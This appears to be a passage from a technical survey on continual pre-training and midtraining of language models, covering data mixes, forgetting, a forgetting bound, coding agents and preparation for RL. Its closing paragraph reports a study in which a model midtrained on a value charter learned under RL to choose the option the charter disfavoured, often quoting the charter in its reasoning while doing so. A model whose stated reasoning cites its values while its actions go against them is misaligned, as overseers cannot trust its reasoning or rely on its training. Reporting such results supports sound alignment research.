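Choosing text to fill gaps in a model's knowledge can increase forgetting. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) compared training on medical texts that were hard for a language model to predict, easy to predict, or chosen at random. The hard texts raised the model's average on two sets of medical questions by 1.3 points, the random texts raised it by 0.2, and the easy texts lowered it by 0.5, but these differences are within the error margins. The loss of general ability was clearer. The average on five other tests fell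 by 5.2 points after the hard texts and 2.2 after the easy ones. The paper's own selection method avoided most of this loss, gaining 5.5 points on the medical questions and losing 0.4 on the general tests.

Forgetting can also hurt a model's performance on its target. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, trained English-based models further on text in other languages. Models trained without English predicted new text in the target language as well as those trained with some English included. But they soon lost much of their ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which later hurt their performance on tasks in the target language.

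One remedy is to mix general text back in. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) uses almost the same mixture formula as Kang and colleagues, but to set the mix of training data rather than to describe the resulting model. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that adding general text can improve performance on the target as well as preserve old skills. In small models with four million word pieces of target data, adding general web text to the last stage was as effective as having up to 1.87 times as much target data. Adding general text to 200 million word pieces of Basque improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Basque commonsense questions by up to 2%.

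If a model fully retained its pre-training distribution, repeating general text should add little. Kotha and Liang's result therefore suggests that the mixture description becomes inaccurate in longer training, although they often repeated the target data many times, which Kang and colleagues' theory does not cover. In the medical comparison, however, mixing in general text reduced the loss of general ability but lowered the average on medical questions by 2.6 points. Kotha and Liang found the largest benefit when the target data was rare in pre-training, and medical text may be less rare there than Basque.

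A developer who controls pre-training may do better to add specialised text then than to save it all for a separate stage afterwards. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), the company DatologyAI mixed 300 million word pieces of specialised text into the pre-training of a one-billion-weight model, then trained on the same text again at the end. Compared with saving all of it for the end, this lowered the final error by 2.0% on written music, 1.5% on mathematical proofs and 0.8% on chemistry, the closest of the three to ordinary web text. With smaller collections, adding the text later in pre-training worked better, because starting early meant repeating it too often.

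## Midtraining in language models

Midtraining is a stage before post-training in which developers mix specialised data into a language model's general training text. Post-training covers fine-tuning on example answers and the reinforcement learning (RL) that often follows. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) report in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that leading models of all kinds now go through midtraining, though developers have published little about how they do it.

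During midtraining, the model usually still predicts the next token (word piece), so the stage resembles continued pre-training more than MUPPET. But its data often include labelled tasks and worked solutions, and it has the same purpose as pre-finetuning. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes three changes that developers make in this phase: better or more specialised data, a new learning-rate schedule, and longer texts.

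### What developers put in the mix

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the research institute Ai2, lists the full contents of a 100-billion-token midtraining mix. About a third is web pages and PDFs, which the developers kept so that the data would not change too abruptly. Code and synthetic mathematics make up about a fifth each, questions with answers 14%, worked reasoning 8% and instructions 6%. Most of the instruction data comes from FLAN, so a multi-task mixture like those of 2021 is now a small part of a much larger training phase.

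To test a candidate dataset, the Ai2 team typically mixes 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web text, trains a model on the mix, and compares that model with one trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. This separates the effect of the new data from the effect of more training. The best candidates go into trial runs of the full 100 billion tokens. The team then fine-tunes these models on instructions to check that the gains remain after fine-tuning.

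Some of the data closely resembles the tests. For each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the team generated 100 similar problems with solutions. In a small trial, this data raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. Such a gain is weak evidence of general ability, as are MUPPET's results on its own training tasks.

Other developers midtrain on far more tokens. *GLM-5* (2026) describes three stages totaling 1.55 trillion tokens, with the maximum text length increasing from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. The data include 160 billion tokens of software problem reports paired with proposed code changes. Liquid AI midtrains its LFM2.5 models on 2.4 trillion tokens, according to *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026). *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar sequence under other names: 10 trillion tokens of general pre-training, 1 trillion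 of "intensive" pre-training on the best part of the same corpus, and 0.9 trillion that add longer texts, reasoning data and agent data.

Developers also differ in how much pre-training data they keep. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the pre-training mixture half of the sampling weight, while in *ZGCM-1* (2026) its share falls from 13% to 9% during midtraining. These figures show current practice but are not evidence that any particular size or share works best.

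### Five mixes under controlled conditions

Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on much smaller models. They trained Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million and one billion weights on 128 billion tokens each. The data came from C4, a collection of web text, but at some point in training they replaced part of it with one of five kinds of specialised data. The control model trained on the same number of tokens, all from C4.

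The last column of this table is calculated from the shares and starting points.

| Mix | Specialised share | Start, billion tokens | Specialised tokens seen, billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in many languages | 20% | 12.6 | 23 |
| Mathematics with solutions | 12% | 42 | 10 |
| FLAN instructions | 5% | 84 | 2 |
| General knowledge and dialogue | 20% | 84 | 9 |
| Higher-quality web text | 20% | 84 | 9 |

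They then fine-tuned every model on four target datasets: 5,000 samples of Python code, 7,500 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 1,000 instructions with answers (LIMA) and 13,679 science questions (SciQ). They repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds. The next table gives the one-billion-weight model's error on held-out target examples.

| Mix | Python | School mathematics | Instructions | Science |
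|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.858 |
| Code | 1.888 | 0.927 | 3.315 | 1.873 |
| Mathematics | 2.175 | 0.851 | 3.310 | 1.876 |
| FLAN instructions | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.856 |
| General knowledge | 2.174 | 0.943 | 3.315 | 1.856 |
| Higher-quality web text | 2.175 | 0.943 | 3.314 | 1.857 |

Each number is the average loss, −ln p, on the correct next token. The code mix raised the typical probability of the correct token from 11.4% to 15.1% on Python, and the mathematics mix raised it from 39.0% to 42.7% on school mathematics. Mismatched mixes changed almost nothing, apart from a small gain on mathematics from code and small losses on science from both code and mathematics.

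Liu and colleagues conclude that the benefits are specific to the domain and that broad instruction data has little effect. The table supports the first conclusion well, but the second is less certain because the FLAN mix contained about a tenth as much specialised data as the code mix and started much later. More FLAN data might have had a larger effect. In the smallest model, the FLAN mix raised the Python error from 2.656 to 2.802.

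The smaller models also gained when the match between the midtraining mix and the fine-tuning data was less obvious. In the model with 160 million weights, the general knowledge mix lowered the error on instructions from 3.828 to 3.736, a larger drop than the mathematics mix produced on mathematics (1.163 to 1.114). This benefit had disappeared in the model with one billion weights.

All these results measure error in predicting text. A model can predict the wording of a solution better and still get the answer wrong, and Liu and colleagues do not report whether the fine-tuned models solved more mathematics problems or wrote more programs that run.

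### Measuring how close a mix is to the target

To explain which mixes helped, Liu and colleagues defined the proximity advantage of a mix M for a target T:

PA(M → T) = prox(M, T) − prox(C4, T).

For example, if a mix had a proximity of 0.55 to the target and C4 had 0.40, the advantage would be 0.15. A negative advantage means the mix is further from the target than ordinary web text. The calculation uses the whole mix, so the "code" mix counts as 20% code and 80% web text.

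Proximity depends only on how often each token occurs in the two collections. It is a weighted sum of three measures:

prox = 0.4 × cosine + 0.3 × Jaccard + 0.3 × JS.

The cosine compares the two lists of token frequencies. The Jaccard measure is the share of tokens used in either collection that occur in both. JS, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the frequencies as probability distributions. Liu and colleagues first tried comparing text embeddings, but these gave implausible similarities between code and ordinary language.

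In the smallest model, the correlation between the proximity advantage and the improvement after fine-tuning was 0.869. The correlation was weaker in larger models. There are only 20 pairs of mix and target, and most mixes barely changed the results, so a few strong pairs, such as code with Python, can account for much of a correlation like this.

The measure also ignores token order, so a shuffled program would score the same as the original. In the earlier experiment on long mathematical solutions, shuffling the reasoning steps removed the whole benefit of training on them. Proximity advantage is therefore a quick way to rule out data that is far from the target, but it can't show whether data that looks close is any good.

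### When to start and how much to mix in

Liu and colleagues tested when to add code to pre-training and how large a share to use. On the two smallest models, they varied the starting point from 12 to 105 billion tokens and the code share from 10% to 80%.

The best share of code in the training data depended on when the code was added. A share of 80% gave the lowest error on Python after fine-tuning if the code was added early, but did substantially worse than 10% if it was added at 105 billion tokens, even though it gave the model eight times as much code.

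A larger share of code did not make up for a late start either. The error was lowest with a 10% share starting at 42 billion tokens, higher with 20% starting at 63 billion, and highest with 30% starting at 84 billion. The two later starts did worse even though those models saw about 13 billion tokens of code each, compared with about 9 billion for the first. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less able to adapt as pre-training goes on.

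The learning rate is another possible cause. In the published schedule, it peaks at about 13 billion tokens, then falls to a third of its peak by 83 billion and a tenth by 105 billion, so data added late changes the weights less. This could explain why code added late helps less than code added early, but not why a large share of code added late does worse than a small share.

These results also matter for their claim that midtraining works better than continued pre-training. They compared the two only on the models with 70 and 160 million weights.

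| Model | Target | Web text only | Midtraining mix | Specialised text only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | Python | 2.656 | 2.504 | 2.530 |
| 70 million | School mathematics | 1.384 | 1.339 | 1.383 |
| 160 million | Python | 2.314 | 2.134 | 2.219 |
| 160 million | School mathematics | 1.163 | 1.114 | 1.159 |

The mix did better than continued pre-training in all four comparisons, and models trained on it also predicted web text better. But the code mix started at 12.6 billion tokens and the all-code run at 83 billion, so the two runs differ in timing and learning rate as well as in mixing. They probably also differ in the amount of code. If both ran to 128 billion tokens, the all-code model saw about 45 billion tokens of code, twice as much as the model trained on the mix.

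The comparison for mathematics has a further problem, because the two runs may differ in how much data they repeated. The all-mathematics run started at 105 billion tokens, which leaves room for 23 billion more, but the collection has only 12 billion. Unless the run stopped early, the model trained on the data almost twice, while the run on the mix did not repeat any.

Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping some general data in the training mix works better. Their experiment on timing supports this when midtraining starts late, but when it starts early, the highest share of code did best. A fair test would start both runs at the same point in pre-training.

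### A limit on forgetting

Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that midtraining can reduce forgetting during fine-tuning. They write J_P for the error on pre-training text and J_T for the error on the target. Forgetting after K fine-tuning steps is the rise in pre-training error,

Δ = J_P(θ_K) − J_P(θ₀).

The argument has five steps:

1. If the pre-training error is a smooth function of the weights, its slope and curvature limit how fast it can rise:

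 J_P(θₖ₊₁) ≤ J_P(θₖ) + ∇J_P(θₖ)·(θₖ₊₁ − θₖ) + (L_P/2)‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²,

 where L_P is the largest curvature.

2. Each fine-tuning step changes the weights by −η∇J_T(θₖ). Substituting this gives

 J_P(θₖ₊₁) − J_P(θₖ) ≤ −η∇J_P(θₖ)·∇J_T(θₖ) + (L_Pη²/2)‖∇J_T(θₖ)‖².

3. Adding up all K steps leaves Δ on the left, because the errors in between cancel.

4. If the steps are small enough, each one lowers the target error by at least (η/2)‖∇J_T(θₖ)‖². The total drop can't exceed the distance from the starting error to the lowest possible error J_T*, so

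 Σ‖∇J_T(θₖ)‖² ≤ (2/η)(J_T(θ₀) − J_T*).

5. Putting this into the sum gives the final bound:

 Δ ≤ −η Σ ∇J_P(θₖ)·∇J_T(θₖ) + L_Pη(J_T(θ₀) − J_T*).

The first term measures conflict, and is positive when the direction that improves the target error makes the pre-training error worse. The second term measures effort, which is how far the model's target error, J_T(θ₀), is above the best possible value. Midtraining on suitable data reduces the effort term by lowering J_T(θ₀).

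As an example, suppose a model has a single weight, θ. Its pre-training error is θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0, and its target error is (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 1. Both errors have a curvature of 1. Fine-tuning takes two steps with a learning rate of η = 0.5, starting from θ = 0 without a middle stage or θ = 0.5 with one.

| | No middle stage | With a middle stage |
|---|---|---|
| Weight after fine-tuning | 0.750 | 0.875 |
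| Conflict term | 0.125 | 0.219 |
| Effort term | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| Upper limit on forgetting | 0.375 | 0.281 |
| Actual forgetting | 0.281 | 0.258 |
| Final pre-training error | 0.281 | 0.383 |

The middle stage reduces the effort term to a quarter but increases the conflict term. Both the bound on subsequent forgetting and the actual forgetting fall. The model still ends up worse on the pre-training text because the middle stage itself raised the error on that text from 0 to 0.125, which the bound does not include. Keeping general text in the middle-stage mix should limit this earlier damage.

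Reducing the upper limit on forgetting does not prove that a model forgets less. Actual forgetting could rise from 0.10 to 0.20 even as the limit falls from 0.375 to 0.281. Liu and colleagues present the argument as a sketch and don't claim that its assumptions hold throughout the training of a large model.

Their experiments measure the final error on web text, which includes damage from the middle stage. With the code mix, this error after fine-tuning on Python fell from 5.032 to 4.608 in the model with 410 million weights, but only from 3.075 to 3.070 in the model with one billion. The larger model's learning rate in fine-tuning was less than a quarter of the smaller model's, so there was probably less forgetting to prevent. The mathematics mix still helped the larger model, lowering the error after fine-tuning on mathematics from 3.134 to 3.018.

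Liu and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors before and after fine-tuning on code. They used linear centred kernel alignment, a measure that equals 1 when two sets of vectors have the same geometry. In models midtrained on code, the last layer's vectors changed less during fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models ended up similar with or without midtraining. This fits the idea that midtraining makes some of the changes that fine-tuning would otherwise make.

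### Larger models for software engineering

Singhal and colleagues tested midtraining at NVIDIA on models with 30 and 120 billion weights to improve coding agents, which work through a software task by reading files, running commands and checking the results. Their training mix is 41% code changes with the surrounding discussion, 20% whole code repositories, 20% text from pre-training, 10% records of agents at work, and smaller amounts of other data.

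They then fine-tuned models with and without midtraining on the same 100 billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. For the midtrained results, the smaller model was midtrained on 500 billion tokens and the larger on 280 billion. A dash marks a test that the main comparison does not include.

| Test | 30 billion: without / with | 120 billion: without / with |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.7 / 64.5 | 72.9 / 74.3 |
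| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.8 / 62.8 | 69.0 / 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 / 35.5 | 53.9 / 51.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 22.6 / 23.6 | – |
| DeepSWE | – | 11.7 / 15.7 |
| BrowseComp | – | 61.8 / 64.8 |

The smaller model improved on all four of its tests and the larger one on three of its five. Each comparison is a single run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise. The larger model's clearest gain was on DeepSWE, which has the longest and hardest tasks.

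These are task scores after extensive fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues' experiment does not include. But the NVIDIA baseline was not trained on the extra 280 or 500 billion tokens. Singhal and colleagues did not test using those tokens for longer pre-training or fine-tuning, so the results can't show that a separate phase is the best use of that computation.

The agent records mattered most, although they are only a tenth of the mix. In an earlier experiment with 100 billion tokens, midtraining without them raised the SWE-bench Verified score only from 59.7 to 60.5 and lowered the Terminal-Bench score from 22.9 to 18.5. Midtraining on the full mix gave scores of 63.5 and 25.1. The records resemble the fine-tuning data, so this result fits the finding that closeness to the target matters, but part of the benefit may come from what is effectively more fine-tuning.

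Midtraining had a larger effect when the researchers changed the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. Averaged over six harnesses, midtraining raised the smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 48.1 to 59.8. The gain was only 3.8 points on OpenHands, the harness used for the other SWE-bench results. Testing with a single standard harness can therefore miss much of the benefit.

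For the smaller model, higher learning rates brought larger gains on agent tasks but hurt mathematics more. After 100 billion tokens of midtraining at the lowest of three rates, its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 79.7 to 78.8. At the highest rate it fell to 61.7, even though a fifth of the data came from pre-training. Singhal and colleagues still used the highest rate for the model's main run because of the gains on agent tasks.

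They also found that tests of the model before fine-tuning, including its error on held-out code, did not reliably predict its scores afterwards. Short fine-tuning runs predicted them better. Liu and colleagues report errors measured after fine-tuning, which avoids part of this problem.

### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

In RL, a model learns from its own attempts, so it needs to succeed occasionally before it can improve. Midtraining can teach the skills needed for those first successes. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using models with 100 million weights and artificial arithmetic problems so they knew exactly what each model had seen.

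Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Midtraining and RL both used problems with 11 to 14 operations, and the researchers divided a fixed amount of computation between the two stages. On new problems with 11 to 14 operations, allocating 80% to midtraining and 20% to RL gave the best single-attempt accuracy. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which no stage had covered, using most of the computation for RL after a modest amount of midtraining worked better. Midtraining followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on these hardest problems.

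The computation may not have been equal. Zhang and colleagues convert RL into training tokens with the formula

T ≈ (5/3) × N × r × L,

where N is the number of problems, r = 6 the attempts at each, and L = 2,048 the tokens per attempt. The RL-only run had 100 steps of 1,024 problems, which comes to about 2.1 billion tokens. The midtraining-only run had 1 billion. If these figures are right, the comparison favoured RL, and midtraining did well in spite of it.

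*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested the same sequence on existing models with 3 to 24 billion weights, midtraining each on about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science, conversation and general web text. The table gives average scores across mathematics, code and science tests for three of the models.

| Model | Original | After midtraining | After midtraining and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
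| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 21.1 | 29.7 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 11.2 | 29.5 | 41.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.2 | 25.1 | 35.1 |

RL without midtraining achieved much less. Granite scored about 37 points lower in mathematics and 14 lower in code than it did with both stages, and Llama and Mistral stayed near zero on competition problems. The scores in the last column are slightly inflated because Runwal and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each RL run.

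Much of the improvement probably comes from learning to reason at length. On 200 mathematics problems, Granite's median answer grew from 120 tokens to 2,254 after midtraining, and its accuracy rose from 16.9% to 75.5%. The midtraining data contain many long worked solutions, which the models in the RL-only runs had not seen, so the comparison can't show whether ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions would have prepared the models equally well.

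The choice of midtraining data still mattered after RL. Adding science to Granite's midtraining mix of mathematics and code raised its science score after RL from 35.5 to 52.9, while adding science to the RL data instead raised it only to 35.7. With RL but no midtraining, Granite scored within about five points of the version midtrained on science. On these figures, midtraining on mathematics and code alone left the model about ten points worse at science than no midtraining, which would be a clear case of negative transfer.

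RL made similarly small changes to the weights with or without midtraining, but those changes helped far more after midtraining. In Granite, RL moved the weights by 0.03% of their overall size after midtraining and 0.04% without it, whereas midtraining moved them by 17.5%.

Runwal and colleagues also found that later midtraining worked better, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. A three-billion-parameter model scored 65.9 on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, when midtraining started from an earlier checkpoint, and 77.4 when it started from the finished base model. But the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the earlier checkpoint apparently never got the rest of its pre-training, whereas all of Liu and colleagues' models received the same total amount of training.

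Other recent work also finds benefits that last through RL. In *MidTool* (2026), models with four and eight billion weights learned faster during RL if they had first midtrained on tool use. Models without midtraining nearly caught up on the training tasks but remained clearly behind on three separate benchmarks. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) used midtraining on solutions that the model had produced itself, using 16 different approaches. This raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 44.2% to 48.1%.

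*Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes from this line of research that developers should choose midtraining data for the skills that RL will need, rather than for the highest scores before RL begins.

### Damage and effects that do not last

Runwal and colleagues' results include several large losses in general performance, although they describe it as preserved. Granite's HellaSwag score fell from 83.5 to 78.1. The largest model, Mistral-Small with 24 billion weights, fell from an average of 75.0 to 69.5 across six general tests.

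Midtraining hurt performance most on long texts. Granite's score on finding information in texts of 128,000 tokens fell from 59.1 to 6.5, because midtraining used texts of at most 8,192 tokens. Averaging in a small share of the original model's weights and then training briefly on long texts raised the score to 42.2. Singhal and colleagues avoided this problem by midtraining on texts of up to 256,000 tokens.

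A strong base model may have little to gain from midtraining. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), midtraining Qwen3-8B-Base in the style of fine-tuning lowered its average on mathematics and science tests, with or without added reasoning. A form of RL after this stage, still before post-training, raised the average to 36.6%, slightly above the original 35.7%. In Runwal and colleagues' experiment, Nemotron-H solved 66.6% of the 200 mathematics problems before midtraining, 61.6% after it, and 83.0% after subsequent RL.

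Later training can also override what a model learned in midtraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) midtrained a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on a charter meant to guide its choices, then trained it by RL on a task where the reward did not determine which motive the model should follow. Without written reasoning, the midtrained model's behaviour differed from that of a control model by only 8%, and both reliably learned to choose the option that the charter did not favour. When the midtrained model reasoned in writing, it often used ideas from the charter and sometimes quoted it word for word, but still made the same choice.
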